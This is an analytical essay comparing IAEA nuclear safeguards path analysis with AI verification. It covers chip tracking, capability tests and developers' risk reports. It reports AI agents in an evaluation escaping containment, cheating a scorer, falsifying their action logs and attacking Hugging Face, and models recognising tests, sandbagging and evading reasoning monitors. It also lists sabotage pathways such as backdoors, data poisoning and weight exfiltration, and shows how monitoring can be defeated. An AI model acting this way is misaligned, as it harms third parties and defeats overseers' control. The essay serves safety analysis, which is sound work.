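Every path needs chips, electricity, training software, data and at least a few people who know how to run the training. The state doesn't have to build a new site, since it can use a declared data centre or an existing warehouse. It also doesn't have to smuggle chips if it already has enough.

A state may also be able to skip most of the training if a company has published the weights of a capable model, which the state can download and train further. At 10²³ FLOP, this further training would take only 29 chips for 100 days. A state that smuggled in spent fuel would similarly avoid having to build a reactor, but that fuel would be missing from somewhere, whereas copying published weights leaves no shortfall to find. Scher and colleagues' separate limit on further training covers this step, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it at such small sites.

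Skilled staff are harder to do without. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for inspectors to watch for unexplained job changes and interview those most likely to know about an undeclared run. A violator would need fewer skilled staff if it followed a published recipe, and Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research.

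Chips are the best place to concentrate verification, because all four paths depend on them and a missing chip can be a sign of either diversion or a dispersed run. The difficulty is accounting for the chips that already exist. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work, enough for more than 300 runs of the size in the example.

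The chips that inspectors miss could be a small percentage of the total and still be enough for a large training run. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China in which inspectors would locate 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* puts the group's central estimate of what China could hide at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. A violator who could use them all together would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. The group stresses that it is very uncertain about these figures.

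### How falling compute needs change the map

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher cites Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, the number of H100s needed to match the example's model in 100 days would fall quickly.

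| Time for compute needs to halve | Today | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2,900 | 880 | 150 |
| 8 months | 2,900 | 360 | 16 |
| 5 months | 2,900 | 100 | 1 |

The five-year figures are probably too low for a world with an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better algorithms, and Scher guesses that this would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. Some important improvements also work differently in small and large runs, so a violator with few chips might not get their full benefit.

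A ban on research would be hard to verify, however. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

The significant quantity of plutonium and the time a reactor needs to produce it stay almost the same from year to year, so an analyst can leave much of a state's plutonium map unchanged until the state builds or buys something. Enrichment has changed more, since centrifuges fit in much smaller buildings than calutrons did, but that change took decades. An AI map can go out of date even if the state does nothing, because a researcher elsewhere may publish a more efficient method.

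Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for secret sites to be the first method to fail as training requires less compute. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should work for longer, because inspectors can follow each chip, however few a run needs. This assumes that training still needs specialised AI chips. If consumer graphics cards became good enough, chip tracking would fail too, because the records would not include those cards.

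Each entry on an AI path map therefore needs an expiry date. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, which requires a 290 MW site that satellites can easily find. If compute needs halve every eight months, a 10 MW site will be enough in a little over three years, even without more efficient chips. An analyst who kept the same map for five years, the IAEA's limit for a plausible path, would rely for almost two of those years on satellites that might well miss the site.

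## Separate tests of AI models compared with tests of whole tasks

An inspector who could account for every AI chip in a country would still not know what the models trained on them can do. Developers try to find out by giving each new model separate tests. One might measure how well the model answers questions about laboratory work, and another how well it breaks into a single program. Causing the harms that developers fear takes many steps, so the value of these tests depends on how well they predict a model's performance on the whole task.

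### How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds called High and Critical, and a model that reaches either one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports its decisions in a system card, which describes a new model's tests and safeguards. In November 2026, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted the card for OpenAI's two latest models. OpenAI judged both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

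Several biology tests in the GPT-6.2 system card were new. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model reads about an unpublished experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test. In another, the model invents methods for predicting things like protein stability. A third, by the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory job the model can do on its own, and is the only one that comes close to testing a whole task. The usual set of tests is longer, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published three weeks earlier for a life-science model, lists eight separate biology and chemistry tests.

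Separate tests have much the same merits that governments saw in the Safeguards Criteria. A developer can repeat a test hundreds of times and give the next model the same questions, which makes models easy to compare. Developers rely on such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, supports its assessment partly with the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. The tests are also easy to audit, because an outsider with the questions and the marking scheme can rerun them.

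An auditor can check the scores more easily than the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains about another Anthropic model that the company does not make clear how high a result would have triggered its next biology threshold. Without that figure, an auditor could confirm every score and still not know whether the decision followed from them.

The scores also describe a model, not the product people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Both have the same underlying ability, but someone planning an attack would find Mythos much more useful.

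### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025 the leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on three written tests.

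The participants worked alone for eight weeks. They received no protocols, and their only training was in safety and how to use a language model. The three core tasks were, in sequence, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The written tests had therefore been a poor guide to how much the models would help a novice. OpenAI meanwhile took a more cautious view. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, three weeks into the trial, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. That model belonged to the same family as o3, which the participants could use.

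The trial does not prove that OpenAI was wrong. The number of people who finished differed by only one between the groups, and so few finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When they later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI therefore probably gives a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

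AI appeared more helpful in the results for individual steps than in the final result. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at every step except the last step of assembling the DNA. The models gave good instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of the others. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. An evaluator who counted steps would have reported a consistent advantage for the AI group, even though difficulty with DNA assembly was enough to stop most people from completing the full series of tasks.

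Hong and colleagues think written tests may mislead because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the skill is physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Even this trial was not quite a test of a whole task. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and supplied the DNA for the virus task, so mistakes in assembling it did not carry over to that task. Someone starting from nothing would have more ways to fail. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and would have better models by now. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

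Anthropic has since run a test with experts that is closer to a whole project. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write reports on assigned problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise took place on paper, and the participants were guessing how they would have done without the model.

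### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

A common separate test in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses many of them. But AISI writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even the expert-level challenges "only test specific skills in isolation". It therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

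Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The simpler separate tests had shown little of this gap. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same share as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the biology trial, written tests had suggested that novices would get more practical help than they did. Here, easy tests made the models look alike, although one was much better at a long attack.

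Harder separate tests can have the same problem once models master them. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main suite every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth when AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Yet GPT-5.5 finished the network attack in only 3 of 10 attempts, half as many as the later Mythos. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. It allowed 100 million for the simulated network attack.

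However, the long test is much less precise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, there would still be about a 13% chance that the later one would succeed at least three more times than the earlier one. AISI also had only two of these networks, while its suite of short tasks was large enough to estimate a trend.

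The simulation was also easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### What 95% at each step is worth

If a task has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p³². At 95% per step:

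0.95³² ≈ 0.19

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Small differences on separate tests can therefore matter a lot. By this formula, finishing the attack 3 times in 10 requires about 96.3% success at each step, and finishing it 6 times in 10 requires 98.4%. That gap of two percentage points, which an evaluator might easily dismiss as noise, doubles the attack's success rate.

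The formula can be badly wrong in either direction. It underestimates the chance of success if the model can retry failed steps. If the model gets a second try at each failed step, again with a 95% chance of success, success per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and success at the whole task rises from 19% to 92%. An attacker can also restart the entire attack, and ten independent attempts at 19% each give an 88% chance that at least one works. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. With two separate routes of 32 steps each, the chance that at least one works would be 35%.

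Retries help an attacker much less when defenders are monitoring the network. If every step carried a 3% risk of an alarm that ended the attack, only 38% of attempts would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, even if the model never made a mistake. AISI's network had no such penalty, so a retry there only used more tokens.

Failures are also often correlated, so average scores on separate tests can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model always does the first 31 steps of a 32-step task correctly but can never do the last. It averages 97% on separate tests of the steps but never completes the task, however often it tries. A second model does every step correctly in 95% of its runs and fails every step in the rest. It averages only 95% but completes the task 95% of the time.

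The results for Opus 4.6 are weak evidence of the first pattern. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies about 95.4% success at each step and a 22% chance of finishing, so about two of the ten attempts should have finished, but none did. That would happen by chance about one time in twelve, so it could be bad luck, but the model may also have kept getting stuck at a few hard steps.

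A separate test can miss another kind of failure because it gives the model a clean start. In a long task, the model has to work with whatever it did earlier, including mistakes it has not noticed. Multiplying the scores from separate tests leaves out the failures this causes, so the result can overestimate the model's chance of completing the whole task even when every score is accurate.

### The Hugging Face incident

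In July 2026 a separate test turned into a real attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a given program, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It gave tasks to thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access.

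Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated what happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents broke into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

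No human had told them to do this. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

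OpenAI had examined or built most of the relevant parts separately.

| Part of the incident | What OpenAI had | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at exploiting weaknesses | ExploitGym, which scored each agent on its own task | What many agents could do together |
| Containment | A sealed environment that OpenAI had tested | Unknown flaws that capable agents could find and combine |
| Staying within the task | Safeguards for models that customers use | The same safeguards during this test |
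| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Monitors on many training runs and most internal coding | These evaluations |

None of these covered a large group of agents with tools, a way to communicate and a gap in the containment. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It was only after the incident that OpenAI created a test of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. In that test, using the instructions and software from its public product could cut the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold.

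Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. A longer test of one agent would therefore probably not have shown what the group could do either. Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

Sharing results can make a group of agents much more capable than any one of them. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of completing each step of a 32-step task. If 300 agents try a step independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then tell the rest. The group could therefore do as well on the task as a single agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each step. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would see a 1% success rate at each step and conclude that the whole task was out of reach.

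It is less clear that anyone would have put this path on a map beforehand. One of the three investigators published a personal post on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies these risks for a living was surprised, analysts at OpenAI might well have left the path out or judged it implausible.

By the end of June, though, they would not have needed much foresight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May one team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused a shared service to fail. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, and the leaders handling the failure did not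 realise how much the agents were communicating. The job of an IAEA state evaluation group is to combine such findings. OpenAI seems to have failed in June more because it did not combine its evidence than because it had too few tests.

The evidence about the incident has limits. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company defined their scope and could remove non-public information, though they reported that it had removed nothing important without disclosing it. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and copies of it had taken part in the attack.

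### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a nuclear fuel assembly has the same mass whether or not an inspector is weighing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it does not mention this. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

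This could distort a result. A model might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. During ExploitGym, the agents instead cheated to get a higher score. They had read the published paper about the test, and some looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All those they found were small trials, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

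Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. As thezvi points out, the company's argument depends on the assumption that a sandbagging model would mention doing so at least sometimes in its visible reasoning. That assumption may not hold for long, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. But thezvi agreed with Anthropic that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting Opus 4.6's results much.

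Whole-task tests have this problem too. A simulated company with no defenders may be easy to recognise as a simulation, and a longer task gives a model more chances to detect something artificial. Realistic staff, alarms and background traffic would probably help, but they would also make the test more expensive and harder to repeat exactly.

Whole-task tests also become too easy eventually. AISI expects that it will soon be unable to tell the most capable models apart by testing them on networks without defences, so it is building networks with defences. Even a long test may not show a model's full ability. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

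A whole-task test also covers only the situation its designers built. A test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network would not have covered the incident in which several hundred agents attacked an outside company to find out how they were being scored. Designers can add that situation now only because it has happened.

Separate tests can measure a model's skill at the later steps of a task even if it would get stuck at an earlier one. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the attack, so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking the industrial part. AISI could have measured this with a separate test that started there. The later version got past the office part and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

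## AI risk reports and safety cases organised by path to harm

Testing a model's abilities does not show whether the company running it would notice a harmful action and stop it. Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports that examine this question one path to harm at a time. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to write a similar argument before they continue any frontier training run. Both kinds of document resemble the IAEA's acquisition path analysis (APA) more than a table of test scores does.

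### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, as practice for later models that might cross its threshold for automating AI research. It later promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Anthropic would then not have to prove that a model fell short of the threshold if it could show that the risk was low. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026.

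By sabotage Anthropic means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report leaves out cases in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. It covers eight pathways, in which a model could:

1. do safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks
2. sabotage a particular piece of safety research
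3. hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in code that a later misaligned model could use
4. poison the training data of later models
5. copy its own weights out of the company and operate independently
6. keep running inside the company without authorisation
7. sabotage research at another large AI developer
8. sabotage decisions within a major government

Some of these are single steps rather than whole paths. A backdoor does nothing until another model uses it, and a model that has copied itself to an outside computer has not yet caused a catastrophe. A full path might join several entries, for example if one model planted a backdoor that let its successor escape. The IAEA ends every path at one significant quantity of weapons-usable material, but Anthropic has no such endpoint because nobody can measure an increase in the risk of a later catastrophe the way inspectors can weigh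 nuclear material.

### Sabotaged safety research, step by step

Anthropic gives an example that fits the second pathway, in which a model misrepresents research results a little at a time until staff trust a safeguard that the model later exploits. This path has roughly five steps, and the general evidence in Anthropic's report is relevant to each.

| Step | Anthropic's evidence against it |
|---|---|
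| The model acquires a dangerous goal | Earlier models in wide use showed no sign of one, and researchers who tried to train misaligned models seldom produced consistent or subtle misbehaviour |
| It hides the goal from Anthropic's tests | It is unreliable on complex tasks, and Anthropic tested its ability to sabotage work and pass hidden messages |
| It falsifies results consistently over many tasks | It has limited ability to carry out long plans or to reason without writing the reasoning down |
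| Staff and monitoring miss the false results | Anthropic monitors the model's work, reviews its code and restricts its access |
| Staff rely on the results, and the model exploits the weak safeguard | The same limits on planning make ambitious action difficult while monitoring continues |

Separate tests are useful here as evidence about single steps on a path to harm. A model's score on long software tasks is useful if it helps show whether the model could keep up a deception across many pieces of work, even if the score doesn't predict a catastrophe.

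Anthropic concentrates on the first two steps. It thinks that none of its claims about them is sufficient alone, but that together they make it very unlikely that the model consistently pursues a dangerous goal. It admits that its case is weaker for a model that misbehaves only in certain situations, because the case depends on which situations the company tests. Overall, it judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

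The evidence for the first step is weaker than the number of arguments suggests. To check whether training rewarded the pursuit of power, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 read each training environment and score it from 0 to 100. The check failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. But if Opus 4.5 was poor at recognising such incentives, that weakness would affect every score.

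A model could also skip the first step. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes altering safety research inadvertently, and a model trained to get high scores might fake a result without planning to weaken a safeguard. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had cheated in this way. An IAEA planner would probably put more effort into a step that every version of the path needs, staff accepting a false result. Anthropic could test that step directly by having researchers repeat a sample of important experiments without the model.

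### What the reviewers disputed

METR (2026), the non-profit that later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, reviewed both the original report and a revised version that it received on 3 March. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. According to a machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's two main disagreements were that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

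In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had in fact gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found the relevant transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The model had been told it was attacking a simulation, so the incident doesn't show that it had a dangerous goal. METR's remark about public use also remains true, since the break-in happened before the release. But both organisations had counted a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety, and this one went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months. METR (2025) had already made recommendations about tracking incidents in its review of the 2025 pilot.

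### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026. It keeps the eight pathways but raises the rating for misalignment from very low to low. Separate sections deal with automated research and with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic now sets out eight claims about misalignment, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. A long search that finds no severe misalignment is good evidence of its absence if models can't hide what they do, but otherwise proves very little.

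For harm that staff could still reverse, Anthropic's argument is a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them would happen where monitoring covers its work, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then intervene. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts, that 60% of attempts take place under monitoring, and that monitoring recognises half of these. (The figures are invented.) Each attempt then has a 30% chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one is

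1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This reasoning fails where one success is enough to cause the harm. A model needs to copy its weights to an outside computer only once, and with a 30% chance of discovery it would probably go unnoticed. Even if staff noticed, they might not be able to recover the weights. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible harm, much as the IAEA sets shorter timeliness goals for material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb.

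The reviewers again agreed with the conclusion more than with the argument. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR's October review of the misalignment section questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer can therefore misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold and still be right about the danger, which is a practical reason to assess the routes to harm as well as the threshold.

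### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

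On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models because an agent had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

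The documents would cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how they are approved. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond to the report. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, they prepare to pause every run that depends on that case.

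In the IAEA's procedure, the same group plans the inspections and judges the results. The dissent report is a useful safeguard against this weakness, because at OpenAI someone outside the team would have the job of finding mistaken assumptions.

OpenAI, however, organised its guidelines by type of safeguard rather than by path. A team could describe good training, containment and monitoring without asking whether some path gets past all three. OpenAI also asks for a complete account of the remaining risk, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worries about relying on such lists. He would also count a blocked or abandoned attempt as an incident, which would draw investigators' attention to more of the early steps in a path.

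According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, so a safety case written only for a training run might have missed it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

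OpenAI comes closest to path analysis in its containment tests, in which its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. These were all steps in the Hugging Face attack, and a successful attempt would show the company which step needs a stronger barrier.

### The two methods element by element

| Element | IAEA path analysis | AI risk reports and safety cases |
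|---|---|---|
| Map of possible routes | Built from a catalogue of known ways to make weapons material | Built from routes that the developer's staff have thought of |
| Steps no route can avoid | Every plutonium path needs irradiation and reprocessing somewhere | Most paths need a way round oversight, but there are many such ways |
| Independent observation | Inspectors take their own samples and measurements | Outside evaluators test models but rely heavily on the developer's records |
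| Use of all information | One group combines reports, inspections, images and trade data | Developers combine tests, training records, incidents and logs |
| Intention | Left out | Central to the argument that a model is safe |

The IAEA assesses each state as a whole because a weakness at one site can matter at another. AI assessors usually consider one model or a few, although agents from different models may share the same computers and monitoring. In a METR pilot described in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, assessors instead examined how whole companies used AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part.

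Combining everything a company knows is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for models that might have gained internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, and found three incidents. After discovering a fourth, from January, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further case as serious as those four. The IAEA has far less data on any state, but it has to get much of that data from a government that may be trying to mislead it.

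The two methods differ most in how they treat intention. The IAEA assumes nothing about whether a government wants a bomb, whereas Anthropic relies heavily on evidence that its models do not have dangerous goals. The nearest equivalent to the IAEA's rule is a case in the August report where Anthropic supposes that a model has such a goal, pursues it everywhere and has hidden it. Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm in this case, which is much less reassuring than its overall rating of low risk.

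Anthropic has some reason to use evidence about goals. Researchers can run a model thousands of times in invented situations and study its training, which nobody can do with a government. But this evidence is weaker if the model recognises the tests. A sensible report would therefore give two results, one that relies on the model's apparent goals and one that does not.

### What path analysis adds

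The four incidents at Anthropic show how mapping paths to harm can help direct effort towards a gap. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

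Each of these conditions might have been harmless by itself. A model without safeguards can't attack anyone from a sealed environment, and a connected model with its safeguards on would probably have refused. A model told that it was on the open internet would have had more reason to hold back. Scoring the models' hacking skill would have revealed nothing about this combination of conditions. An analyst who asked what stopped each model from reaching a real company would have found that only one network setting did, and could have had someone check it.

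The analyst would not have needed to know why the models acted as they did, because disconnecting the network stops a model that has misunderstood its instructions as well as one that is deliberately trying to escape. Investigators still disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of AI agents after an incident, and waiting for agreement would delay simple precautions.

### Can anyone list all the paths?

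The physics of fission limits the paths on the nuclear map, because scientists know of only so many ways to produce weapons material. AI analysts have no comparable theory for judging whether their list is complete. Anthropic's pilot had nine pathways. One of them, leaking the developer's secrets, no longer had its own entry in February 2026, although such leaks were still possible. The August report claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", largely on the grounds that staff tried hard and could think of nothing else important.

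None of the eight pathways is a break-in at an outside company to learn how an automatic scorer works. Anthropic could fairly reply that its report concerns catastrophes and that the Hugging Face attack was not one. But a similar attack on a hospital or a power company could be far more serious, and its motive would be just as hard to predict.

Analysts can partly address the problem of unlisted paths by protecting steps that those paths would also need. A model has to run on a computer, and to affect the outside world it needs a connection, a credential or a person who acts on its output. If staff control these, they don't have to foresee every purpose a model might use them for. The set of nuclear paths is also less certain than the physics suggests, because foreign help can open a route that a state could not build alone, as it did in Syria.

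### Assessments that go out of date

On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, 16 weeks after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. A developer can train a model with capabilities its predecessor lacked in 16 weeks, whereas a state would rarely acquire a reprocessing plant that quickly.

New abilities can also weaken a safeguard that used to work. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A safety argument that relied on monitoring the model's reasoning would need revising for the new model, even if the list of paths to harm had not changed.

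Anthropic revises its reports every few months, which helps but leaves gaps between revisions. OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before each run continues, and to pause when someone finds a flaw, follows changes more closely. A full reassessment might take months, so developers could also use separate, quicker tests to decide when to reopen part of a report. For example, if a report relies on the claim that a model can't carry out a plan over several days, the developer could test every new version for this ability, perhaps in an afternoon, and reopen each path that depends on the claim as soon as a version passes.

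### One cause behind several failures

Several safeguards protect a company much less if one hidden problem can defeat them all. Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the evidence that a model has no dangerous goal. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic admits its models may also understand its monitoring better than it believes. That would weaken the system meant to catch a dangerous model if the evidence from tests was wrong.

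This undermines the calculation in which ten attempts gave a 97% chance of discovery. If there is a one in ten chance that the model can tell exactly where monitoring is absent and acts only there, the overall chance of discovery falls to about 87%, and no number of further attempts could raise it above 90%. The Jülich group's method of multiplying detection probabilities has the same flaw when one deception hides every step of a nuclear path.

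The remedy is to include safeguards that fail for different reasons. OpenAI describes cutting whole computing clusters off from the internet as well as monitoring the models that run on them. Writing innocent-looking reasoning might get a model past the monitoring, but it would not give the model an internet connection. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, found weaknesses in the monitoring there, though current models would struggle to exploit them. Such tests are useful, but a company that fixed every weakness it knew of could still have an unknown one that affected several safeguards at once.

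### Developers assessing themselves

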